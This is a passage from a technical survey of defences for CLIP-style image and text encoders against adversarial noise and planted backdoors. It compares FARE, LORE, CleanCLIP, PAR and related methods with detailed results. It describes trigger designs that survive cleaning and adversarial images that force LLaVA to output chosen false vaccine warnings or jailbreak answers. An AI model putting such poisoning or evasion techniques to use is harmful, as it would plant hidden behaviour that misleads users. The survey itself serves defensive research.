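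Pairing clean images with their own adversarial versions did a little better. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16/255, the best paired model had 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best model that used adversarial training alone. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best figures were 16.5% with pairing and 16.3% without, and pairing lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even these gains reflected real robustness.

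The same can happen with any distance penalty that relies on a gradient search during training, because the loss also falls when the search stops working. Only a test with a stronger attack than the one used in training can detect this.

### FARE step by step

FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, applies the penalty to CLIP's image embedding. Training repeats the following steps.

1. A frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, computes the embedding of a clean image $x$. This is the anchor.
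2. An inner loop looks for the altered image $z$, within the budget $\epsilon$, whose embedding under the current encoder $\phi$ lies furthest from the anchor. It uses ten PGD steps of 1/255 each.
3. An outer loop holds $z$ fixed and changes the weights of $\phi$ to bring $\phi(z)$ closer to the anchor.

The loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

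This one term also protects the model's normal behaviour. The unaltered image is itself within the budget, so the maximum can't be smaller than the clean image's own drift:

$$\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2\le L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x).$$

A low true loss therefore keeps clean embeddings near their original positions, and by FARE's theorem their similarities to any text change little.

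The training needs no labels or captions because the frozen encoder supplies the target from the image alone. TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues, needs labels because it trains the encoder to match each perturbed image to the sentence for its correct ImageNet class. Schlarmann and colleagues object that this ignores the effect on every other sentence. TeCoA's loss also uses cosine similarity, so training can change the length of an embedding, which matters for the many vision-language models that use embeddings without normalising them.

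FARE fine-tunes CLIP for two passes over ImageNet, which takes about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. The choice of distance function hardly matters. In a test on a smaller encoder, replacing the squared Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences changed every average accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

### FARE's results

The main tests used CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues trained one version of FARE with a budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255, labelled FARE-2 and FARE-4 below, and did the same for TeCoA. They attacked the models with two methods from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, running each for 100 steps. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, across 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

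| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE-2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE-4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's clearest advantage is in clean accuracy, where it beats the matching TeCoA model by about seven points. TeCoA does better on ImageNet itself, whose labels were used to train it. At 4/255, TeCoA-4 scores 44.3% and FARE-4 scores 33.3%.

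The averages also obscure large losses on some datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE-4. On PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, FARE-4 scored 50.0% clean and 50.2% under both attacks. These scores are at chance level, and attacks rarely change the output of a classifier that gives nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 both average about 31% at 4/255, so FARE loses its half-point lead there but keeps its lead at 2/255.

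Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo connect a CLIP image encoder to a language model, which describes pictures or answers questions about them. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only the encoder. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. On COCO photographs, replacing the original encoder with FARE-4 lowered LLaVA's score on clean images from 115.5 to 102.4 but raised its score under attack at 4/255 from 3.1 to 40.9. On the VQAv2 set of visual questions, its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.3% on clean images and rose from 0.0% to 30.5% under attack.

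With the FARE encoders, attacks still made LLaVA's captions much worse, but they rarely forced it to write a particular sentence. The attackers chose six sentences, including false warnings about vaccines and a link to a website, and tried each on 25 images with 10,000 search steps. At 4/255 they succeeded every time with the original encoder, three times in 150 with FARE-2 and never with FARE-4. Attacks with 500 steps had been much less effective, even against the original model.

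Results on jailbreaking were weaker. When given an adversarial image at a budget of 64/255, LLaVA answered 36 of 40 prompts harmfully with the original encoder and 23 with FARE-4. Even without a perturbation, the counts were 12 and 13. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overstate the protection.

### Sim-CLIP and the choice of distance

Hossain and Imteaj (2024) replace FARE's Euclidean distance with cosine similarity in *Sim-CLIP*. They argue that distances in high-dimensional spaces become nearly uniform, so an image may seem almost as far from its own perturbed version as from an unrelated picture. They also argue that the squared distance favours pixel-level similarity over meaning.

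Neither argument is convincing as it stands. FARE measures distance between embeddings, so it does not compare pixels. The two distances are equivalent for vectors of length 1, so any crowding in high dimensions affects both. The cosine differs in ignoring the embedding's length. Sim-CLIP treats this as a benefit, while FARE treats it as a risk for models that use the length.

Sim-CLIP also drops the frozen copy. A single encoder produces the clean representation $R_c$ and the perturbed one $R_p$, and training minimises

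$$-\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(R_p,\mathrm{sg}(R_c)\big)+\cos\big(R_c,\mathrm{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big],$$

where sg is the stop-gradient. The first term moves the perturbed representation toward the clean one, and the second does the reverse. Hossain and Imteaj present this as their protection against collapse, and as cheaper than the large batches or additional encoders in earlier methods.

The stop-gradient in Sim-CLIP's loss does not prevent collapse, however. Each term supplies the part of the gradient that the other blocks, so together they give exactly half the gradient of $-\cos(R_p,R_c)$ without a stop-gradient. SimSiam also passes one side through a small extra network, which breaks the symmetry. Sim-CLIP's loss has no such network, and a collapsed encoder would still reach its minimum. The trained encoders did not collapse, since models using them still captioned clean images well. This is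 probably because training started from a working CLIP model and made only small updates over two passes through ImageNet.

Sim-CLIP also describes the perturbation inconsistently. The method supposedly discards class labels, but its formula for finding the perturbation maximises the classification loss against the true label.

In Hossain and Imteaj's tests, Sim-CLIP usually beats FARE by a few points. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA's COCO captions scored 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE, both trained at 4/255. FARE did slightly better in some cases, such as on VizWiz questions at 2/255, where it scored 31.3% and Sim-CLIP 29.3%.

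These scores are not comparable with those in the FARE paper. For OpenFlamingo's COCO captions at 4/255, Hossain and Imteaj give FARE-4 a score of 56.1, while Schlarmann and colleagues measured 22.8. That difference is several times the gap between the two methods. The undefended model also scored higher in Hossain and Imteaj's tests, 5.6 compared with 1.1, which suggests that their attack was weaker.

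### LORE and the cost in clean accuracy

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, raise a more practical objection. They found that clean accuracy dropped sharply and erratically early in FARE training, most severely with large training budgets such as 8/255 and 10/255. In their account, the training quickly pulls clean embeddings away from their original positions, and the encoder may never recover what it lost.

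An obvious repair is to add a penalty on clean drift, $\lambda\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$, with a fixed weight $\lambda$. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that this gave a poor trade, with each gain in robustness costing a lot of clean accuracy. LORE sets a limit on the drift instead:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2\le\rho\,\big\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

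The number $\rho$ limits how far a clean embedding may move relative to its length. LORE enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the constraint is broken and falls while the embedding is well within the limit. A small second network sets this weight separately for each image. Training alternates between several updates of the encoder and one update of the small network, so the penalty concentrates on images whose embeddings have moved too far.

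If the constraint holds, no cosine similarity between a clean image and a text changes by more than $2\sqrt\rho$. This guarantee is loose. At $\rho=0.1$, the value used in one of LORE's main demonstrations, an embedding may move by up to 32% of its length, and the bound on the cosine change is 0.63. Protecting the 0.05 margin in the earlier worked example would require $\rho$ below about 0.00016. The case for LORE therefore depends on its measured results.

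Khodabandeh and colleagues compared the two methods on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, using the same 13 datasets and two attacks as FARE's tests. All the models in this table were trained at 4/255. The middle row comes from the FARE paper's experiments on the same type of encoder.

| Model | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, trained by Khodabandeh and colleagues | 44.7 | 30.1 | 18.2 |
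| FARE, trained by Schlarmann and colleagues | 48.6 | 33.7 | 21.9 |
| LORE | 50.2 | 35.0 | 22.5 |

LORE gains between four and six points over its own baseline in every column, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points over the better FARE model. Small differences in evaluation may affect this comparison, but much of LORE's advantage here seems to come from a weak baseline.

The evidence for LORE is stronger when the training budget is large. Khodabandeh and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, and tested it on ImageNet. With the smallest version and a training budget of 8/255, LORE reached 75.1% clean accuracy and FARE 55.1%. Under attack at 8/255, LORE reached 13.7% and FARE 8.1%. At a training budget of 4/255, LORE still had better clean accuracy (77.3% to FARE's 69.2%), but the two were about equal under attack at 4/255 (30.3% for LORE and 30.7% for FARE).

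### Image encoders in 2026

Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, try to combine FARE's strength on unfamiliar classes with TeCoA's strength on the classes it was trained on. Their method, CARE, trains one encoder of each kind at the same time. The TeCoA encoder learns to match the FARE encoder's embeddings of clean images, and the FARE encoder learns to match the TeCoA encoder's class scores for those images. The final model is a running average of the two encoders' weights. Nguyen and colleagues report that it outperforms both methods trained separately. Unlike FARE alone, however, CARE needs labels, because its TeCoA encoder is trained on them.

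Other work suggests that the choice of training data can matter as much as the form of the loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) perturbs web images and trains CLIP to match them to their original captions, using a contrastive loss like the one used to pretrain CLIP. The same loss did not improve robustness when applied to ImageNet images and sentences naming their classes. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) uses FARE's loss and frozen anchor for robots and other systems that must predict how their surroundings will change. Generic ImageNet images worked poorly there, and the encoder needed images from the task itself.

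There is still no common test for ranking these encoders. FARE and LORE report results for perturbations up to 4/255 or beyond under two AutoAttack methods. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), which trains with varied descriptions of each class, uses 100 steps of PGD at 1/255 on 16 datasets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* also tests at 1/255, on 14 datasets. Its ViT-B/16 encoder has 56.1% clean accuracy, 35.1% under PGD and 33.6% under AutoAttack. The small drop from PGD to AutoAttack is some evidence that the training has not merely hidden the gradients.

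Accuracy falls sharply as the attack budget grows. A LORE encoder trained at 2/255 averages 42.5% under attack at 1/255, 29.6% at 2/255 and 10.8% at 4/255, so a result at 1/255 gives little idea of how an encoder would do at 4/255. At 4/255, the best ViT-L/14 model in FARE's tests got about two thirds of images wrong. All these figures are for adversarial noise and don't measure whether such training removes a planted backdoor.

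### Text encoders

CLIP's text encoder has the same weakness. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, apply FARE's loss to it. With $f$ for the text encoder and $S'$ for an edited version of the sentence $S$, they minimise

$$\max_{d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')\le k}\big\|f(S')-f_{\text{Org}}(S)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The Levenshtein distance $d_{\text{Lev}}$ counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Training uses $k=1$, a single edit.

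Characters are discrete, so the inner loop can't follow a gradient as PGD does. The method, LEAF, first tries a space at 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position where it moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. This takes about 3 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, while the strongest existing attack takes 118 seconds and yields almost the same robustness after training.

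On AG-News, a set of news texts sorted by topic, LEAF raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on one random edit per sentence, with no search, improved accuracy by 9.9 points. Random changes help far more in text than in images, probably because a single edit has no other edits to cancel it out.

One edit can turn a word into another word, such as "cat" into "car". Training on such pairs pulls together embeddings that should stay apart. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed these edits, CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5% after the text training, even though the image encoder was unchanged. Forbidding edits that create new English words removed most of this loss. The training also protects only the encoder that receives it. Only models with both a robust image encoder and a robust text encoder resisted attacks on both pictures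 and text.

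## Contrastive training on augmented inputs, and its blind spots

FARE and similar methods search for a harmful change to every training input, which takes many extra passes through the network. Augmentation takes less computation. It applies automatic edits, such as tilting a picture or swapping two words of a caption, and the model learns to match each edited copy to its original. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to remove backdoors from CLIP.

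### The CleanCLIP objective

When a Blended trigger was added to 500 ImageNet photographs, the squared Euclidean distance between the normalised clean and triggered embeddings averaged 1.62 in a backdoored CLIP model and 0.4 in one trained on clean data, corresponding to cosines of 0.19 and 0.80. This trigger moves even a clean model's embeddings by about $\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63$, so there is no reason for a defence to reduce the shift to zero.

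In the backdoored model, the triggered images formed a separate cluster. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) later found the same with BadCLIP. The triggered images were close to the target's text but apart from the real pictures of the target class. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that the backdoor depends on this link between images and text, and that training each encoder separately on its own kind of data would weaken it.

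CleanCLIP fine-tunes both encoders on clean image–caption pairs. For pair $j$ in a batch of $N$, let $u_j$ and $v_j$ be the embeddings of the image and the caption, and $\tilde u_j$ and $\tilde v_j$ those of their augmented copies. The added loss is

$$L_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_j\cdot\tilde u_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_j\cdot\tilde u_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_j\cdot\tilde v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_j\cdot\tilde v_k/\tau}}\right],$$

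and the full objective is $\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{SS}}$, with both weights normally set to 1. The first fraction is the probability of picking image $j$'s own copy from the copies of all $N$ images, and the second is the same for captions. The image edits come from AutoAugment, a collection of strong distortions, and the text edits from EDA, a set of simple word-level changes.

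As in the CLIP loss, the non-matching pairs in the denominators prevent collapse, because the loss approaches zero only if the encoder keeps different images apart. Let $p_{jk}$ be the probability of matching image $j$ to copy $k$. Training raises $u_j\cdot\tilde u_j$ with a gradient of magnitude $(1-p_{jj})/\tau$ and lowers each $u_j\cdot\tilde u_k$ with $k \neq j$ with a gradient of magnitude $p_{jk}/\tau$, so it most strongly separates the images that are easiest to confuse.

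Unlike a distance penalty, a contrastive loss can be nearly zero while an image and its augmented copy are still far apart. Suppose an image in a batch of 64 has a cosine of 0.7 with its own copy and 0.2 with each of the other 63 copies. With CLIP's multiplier $1/\tau$ at its cap of 100, the right copy is $e^{50}$ times as probable as any other, and the loss is practically zero. The image and its copy are still $\sqrt{2-1.4}\approx0.77$ apart, but training does almost nothing more to bring them together once the model can tell the images apart.

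### The original results

Bansal and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on 3 million image–caption pairs, 1,500 of which carried a trigger. In three of the four attacks (BadNets, Blended and WaNet), they replaced the captions of the triggered images with ones about bananas. In the fourth, they put the trigger only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas. They then fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs. The table gives percentages averaged over the four attacks.

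| Loss used in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.9 | 95.5 |
| CLIP loss alone | 18.2 | 91.7 |
| Augmentation loss alone | 12.6 | 0.6 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.5 | 7.9 |

The augmentation loss removed the backdoor, but without the CLIP loss the images and captions drifted out of alignment and clean accuracy fell by a third. Because this model was weak to begin with, Bansal and colleagues also planted a BadNets backdoor in OpenAI's released CLIP. CleanCLIP lowered the attack success rate on that model from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

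Some of their other results were early signs of the later problems. Removing patch triggers took much more clean data than removing triggers spread over the whole image. With 10,000 clean pairs, the patch attack BadNets still succeeded on 53% of images, and WaNet on 0.2%. The source of the clean data also mattered. BadNets succeeded on 29.3% of images after fine-tuning on one collection of captioned photographs and 2.5% after another, while Blended succeeded on 0% and 19.7% respectively. When they used the same combined loss to train a model from scratch on the poisoned data, three of the four attacks still succeeded.

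CleanCLIP reduced the average squared shift for the Blended trigger from 1.62 to 0.57, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.8%. Ordinary supervised training on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images left a larger shift, 0.71, but an ASR of 0%. The comparison is loose because the supervised model chooses its answers with a trained classifier and CleanCLIP uses text embeddings, but the smaller average shift did not bring a lower ASR.

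### Paraphrases as augmentation

*NCL* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar approach to text classifiers. The defender has to train on poisoned data and has no examples known to be clean. NCL makes three paraphrases of every training text to try to destroy the trigger. A first model, trained on the poisoned data, labels the paraphrases, and the majority label replaces the original one. The final model then trains with a classification loss, a contrastive loss that pulls each text toward its paraphrases, and a weaker contrastive loss that pulls together texts with the same label.

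The results depended heavily on the type of trigger. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, NCL lowered ASR from 100% to 48.3% for rare words and from 99.7% to 20.7% for a fixed sentence. ASR fell less for a biblical writing style (from 90.1% to 70.5%) and an unusual sentence structure (from 97.0% to 83.8%). Average clean accuracy hardly changed.

The relabelling step found 83% of the poisoned labels for word triggers and 77% for sentence triggers, but only 40% for style and 33% for structure. In most of the style and structure cases, the first model still gave the attacker's label to the paraphrases, probably because enough of the trigger had survived the rewording. Pulling such a text toward its paraphrases can't teach the model to ignore the trigger, since both contain it.

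### Triggers that augmentation misses

In images, the same weakness appears with very simple triggers. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, replaced the random noise commonly used in BadNets and Blended attacks with regular patterns. One trigger was a 16 × 16-pixel patch of coloured stripes, each a pixel wide. The others covered the whole picture with faint stripes, pale triangles or the word "Watermarked" in red. Singh and colleagues planted each backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, and then ran CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs.

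On a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, CleanCLIP lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 14.5% for a random-noise patch, but only to 62.3% for a striped patch. When the trigger covered the whole image, the ASR after CleanCLIP was 19.5% for noise, 61.8% for stripes and 42.4% for text. An attacker can therefore make the defence less effective by choosing a different pattern, which requires no access to the model.

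Singh and colleagues suggest that noise triggers are easier to remove because CleanCLIP's augmentations probably include random noise. This explanation is doubtful because AutoAugment's standard operations mainly tilt, shear and recolour pictures and don't add noise. These distortions may disturb a fine random pattern more than they disturb stripes or letters.

Bansal and colleagues found that raising the contrastive weight $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 8 steadily lowered the ASR of a Blended noise trigger with little loss of clean accuracy, and they recommended this when clean data is scarce. When Singh and colleagues raised the weight as far as 1,000 against the striped patch, clean accuracy fell but ASR stayed roughly constant.

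They then added stripes to the augmentations. ASR fell from 61.8% to 0.1% for the striped overlay, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% for the text overlay. Clean accuracy stayed at about 53% for both models. CleanCLIP can therefore remove a structured trigger if its training data contains similar patterns, but learning to ignore stripes does little to make the model ignore text.

A linear encoder $h(x)=Wx$ shows why. Suppose augmentation adds varying amounts of a pattern $a$. The original and its augmented copy have the same embedding only if $Wa=0$. Any trigger $t$ can be written as $t=\beta a+r$, with $r$ perpendicular to $a$, and it moves the embedding by $Wt$. Training removes the effect of $\beta a$ but does not constrain $Wr$. In general, alignment teaches a model to ignore the changes it sees in training, but the model may still respond to others.

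Real encoders are nonlinear and sometimes generalise further. On a different image encoder, ViT-B/32, unmodified CleanCLIP lowered the ASR of the striped overlay from 99.8% to 15.2%, although its augmentations contained no stripes. The ASR of the triangles was still 91.4%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which result to expect.

### How much of the cleaning is due to the loss

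Singh and colleagues also question whether CleanCLIP's contrastive term helps remove the backdoor at all. With Bansal and colleagues' learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the striped patch still had an ASR of 89.1%. Tripling the rate lowered the ASR to 16.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 55.5% to 49.8%. Since a larger weight on the contrastive term had made no difference, they attribute the lower ASR to the model's parameters moving further from their poisoned values.

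This explanation fits the striped patch but does not hold in general. In the original tests, adding the contrastive term to the CLIP loss cut BadNets' attack success rate from 99.8% to 10.5%.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that fine-tuning ViT-B/32 with the CLIP loss alone lowered the ASR of BadNets to 13.7%, while CleanCLIP lowered it to 4.1%, both with 51.4% clean accuracy. Plain fine-tuning thus achieved most of the reduction. It had failed in the original CleanCLIP tests, where the model learned the backdoor throughout pretraining. In this test the backdoor came from a late round of fine-tuning, which may have made it easier to remove.

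CleanCLIP's performance as a baseline depends on the settings used. Against BadCLIP on ResNet-50, earlier work reported an ASR of 89.6% after CleanCLIP, while Singh and colleagues got 40.1% with their own settings, at almost the same clean accuracy.

### PAR: moving away from the poisoned model

Singh and colleagues' own method, PAR ("Perturb and Recover"), instead pushes the embeddings of clean inputs away from the embeddings the poisoned model gives them, and uses the CLIP loss to restore accuracy. It needs no triggered images and no guess about the trigger.

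Let $\phi_P$ and $\psi_P$ be frozen copies of the poisoned image and text encoders, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ the versions in training, all with embeddings of length 1. For a batch $B$ of clean images $x_n$, PAR computes the average squared shift

$$S_\phi=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{n}\big\|\phi(x_n)-\phi_P(x_n)\big\|_2^2,$$

and $S_\psi$ in the same way for the captions. It then minimises

$$L_{\text{PAR}}=L_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb 1[S_\phi\le\tau]\,S_\phi+\mathbb 1[S_\psi\le\tau]\,S_\psi\Big).$$

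Here $\tau$ is a threshold, not a temperature, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The minus sign means that movement lowers the loss. Once an encoder has moved past the threshold, its term switches off and only the CLIP loss acts on it. If the embeddings drift back across the threshold in a later batch, the term switches on again.

Because $S_\phi$ is 2 minus twice the average cosine, it is 0 for unmoved embeddings, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for opposite ones. The default threshold, 2.15, corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075, slightly past perpendicular. FARE pulls embeddings toward the original encoder's clean embeddings, whereas PAR pushes them away from the same kind of reference point.

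The loss alone does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Suppose both encoders applied the same rotation, which turned every embedding by 94.3 degrees. Every squared shift would be 2.15, but the cosines between images and captions would not change, including those between triggered images and the word "banana". CLIP could represent such a rotation, since both encoders end in a linear layer and the embeddings have an even number of dimensions.

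Singh and colleagues report that the CLIP loss rises sharply at the start of training and then falls again. Rotating the image and text embeddings together would leave the loss unchanged, so training must first break some of the alignment between images and text. The model then restores this alignment using only clean pairs, which do not train it to link the trigger to the target again.

PAR leaves embeddings nearly perpendicular to their original positions, so a language model trained on the original embeddings would probably have to be retrained. A FARE encoder can replace the original in LLaVA because its embeddings stay close to their old positions.

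### PAR's results

Singh and colleagues tuned CleanCLIP and PAR on the striped patch with ResNet-50, choosing $\tau$ so that the two had about the same clean accuracy. They kept these settings for the other triggers and for ViT-B/32. The table gives ASR on ImageNet after cleaning, in per cent. Before cleaning, every attack succeeded on more than 85% of images, except the noise overlay on ViT-B/32, which succeeded on 50.9%.

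| Trigger | CleanCLIP, ResNet-50 | PAR, ResNet-50 | CleanCLIP, ViT-B/32 | PAR, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNets) | 14.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 62.3 | 42.4 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Striped overlay | 61.8 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Triangle overlay | 48.7 | 10.3 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Text overlay | 42.4 | 18.1 | 62.9 | 37.3 |
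| WaNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |
| BadCLIP | 40.1 | 30.4 | 19.6 | 18.2 |

PAR does at least as well as CleanCLIP in every row, with similar clean accuracy. Both methods lower accuracy by roughly three to five points. But PAR doesn't reliably remove the striped-patch, text or BadCLIP backdoors, and its advantage is sometimes small. With the target "refrigerator", the striped patch had an ASR of 37.7% after CleanCLIP and 34.4% after PAR. PAR's results for the striped patch with the target "banana" had a standard deviation of 6.1 points over three runs.

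Part of PAR's advantage comes from its learning-rate schedule. On ResNet-50 with CleanCLIP's schedule, the ASR after PAR was 51.5% for the striped patch and 25.4% for the striped overlay. The overlay figure is far above the 0.1% in the table but well below CleanCLIP's 61.8%, so PAR's loss also contributes.

PAR also uses two mild augmentations, added noise and a small blanked-out square. The striped overlay still had an ASR of 18.7% when PAR used only the square, but 0.1% when it used both. PAR therefore still depends on augmentation, though less than CleanCLIP does.

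PAR's advantage over CleanCLIP was larger on ViT-L/14. With the striped patch, ASR was 84.5% after CleanCLIP and 0.0% after PAR. With the text overlay, it was 83.4% and 17.0%. PAR's clean accuracy was three to four points lower than CleanCLIP's in these tests. For SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP with a different matching loss, Singh and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 3.4 without tuning it. ASR with the striped patch was 56.8% after CleanCLIP and 36.6% after PAR, and with the text overlay it was 87.6% and 30.9%.

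A defender may not have 250,000 pairs known to be clean. With 50,000 pairs, PAR on ResNet-50 left the striped patch with an attack success rate of 76.8%. Singh and colleagues therefore tried captioned pictures from an image generator. The table shows the results on ViT-B/32.

| Trigger | Data for PAR | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 250,000 real pairs | 54.4 | 50.1 |
| Striped patch | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0 | 15.9 |
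| Striped patch | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0 | 3.7 |
| Text overlay | 250,000 real pairs | 56.1 | 37.3 |
| Text overlay | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 49.5 | 5.9 |
| Text overlay | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 49.3 | 5.2 |

Synthetic data removed more of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by another four to seven points. A higher threshold gives a similar trade-off with real data. Raising $\tau$ from 2.15 to 2.3 lowered the ASR of the striped patch from 50.1% to 40.6%, and clean accuracy from 54.4% to 52.3%.

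PAR's results are worse when the model has to find captions for an image. Singh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a caption about the target appeared among the first five. By this measure, the triangles still succeeded on 91.5% of images after PAR on ViT-B/32, although their ASR on ImageNet was 15.9%. A higher threshold made little difference.

Even when a defence stopped the model from giving the attacker's answer, the model did not always give the right one. After PAR, the ResNet-50 model ranked a correct caption first for 44.0% of clean pictures but only 27.9% of those with the striped overlay. Some of this gap may come from the stripes obscuring the picture, which would also affect a model without a backdoor.

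PAR lowers clean accuracy whether or not the model has a backdoor. In a ResNet-50 CLIP model without one, clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%. Singh and colleagues also planted a new backdoor in a model they had already cleaned. A second round of PAR reduced the ASR from 98.0% to 0.1%, but lowered clean accuracy again, from 53.7% to 48.2%.

### Feature shift tuning

An earlier method for ordinary image classifiers uses the same push away from the poisoned model, but applies it to the final layer's weights. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) investigated why plain fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors but not others. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning worked when at least 10% of the training data was poisoned and usually failed at 5% or less. In their plots, the final representations of triggered images formed a separate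 group under heavy poisoning but were mixed in with clean images of the target class under light poisoning, which may explain the difference.

They tested this by replacing the final layer with random weights, freezing it, and training only the earlier layers, which forces the representations to change. The attack success rate averaged 15.1% across eight lightly poisoned models, compared with 74.4% after plain fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by nearly three percentage points from its original level.

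Their full method, feature shift tuning, also starts with a random final layer but trains the whole network. With $w$ for the final layer's weights and $w^{\text{ori}}$ for their original, poisoned values, it minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_{\theta,w}(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|w\|=\|w^{\text{ori}}\|.$$

The penalty $\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ is largest when the new weights point in the same direction as the original ones, so minimising it turns them away. Fixing the length of the new weights stops the penalty from falling without limit as they grow. Min, Qin and colleagues would have preferred to separate the clean and triggered representations directly, but that requires access to the trigger, so they used the weights instead.

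PAR and feature shift tuning are similar, although their formulas look different. Because the embeddings have length 1, PAR's text term below the threshold is the average inner product between new and old caption embeddings, minus 1. In a CLIP classifier, the text embeddings serve as the final-layer weights, so PAR penalises nearly the same quantity as feature shift tuning. PAR also has a matching term for images, stops pushing new embeddings away from the old ones at a set distance, and needs captions instead of class labels.

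Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, feature shift tuning with 2% of the original training data lowered average attack success rate (ASR) from 87.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. Without the inner-product penalty, fine-tuning from a random final layer left an ASR of 43.9%. Against an attack designed to keep triggered and clean representations mixed, the full method lowered ASR from 83.0% to 1.4%.

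The penalty mattered much less on Tiny-ImageNet, where the classifier was a larger pre-trained model. The random final layer alone cut average ASR from 95.4% to 1.9%, and adding the penalty cut it to 0.2%. Clean accuracy fell by about five points either way. These attack success rates are much lower than those PAR left for the hardest triggers in CLIP, but Min, Qin and colleagues tested small classifiers with labelled data and did not try the striped patch or the text overlay.

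## Searching for the largest shift in image encoders

Augmentation mainly protects a model against triggers that resemble the edits made to its training images. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can instead search for the image changes that move the embedding furthest, then train the model to ignore them. FARE does this to resist adversarial noise. Against a backdoor, the search may find changes that have the same effect as the trigger, even if they don't look like it.

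For a small change $\delta$, an encoder is roughly linear:

$$h(x+\delta)\approx h(x)+J_x\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $J_x$ describes how the embedding responds to each pixel. The search looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that $J_x$ amplifies most. A backdoor makes some changes unusually powerful, but others may be more powerful still. Suppose $J_x$ amplifies an ordinary change by a factor of 5 and a trigger-like change by a factor of 3. The first search finds the ordinary change, and training weakens its effect. Once its factor has fallen below 3, the search finds the trigger-like change. Repeating the search throughout training can therefore reach a backdoor that a single search at the start would miss.

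### One perturbation for every image

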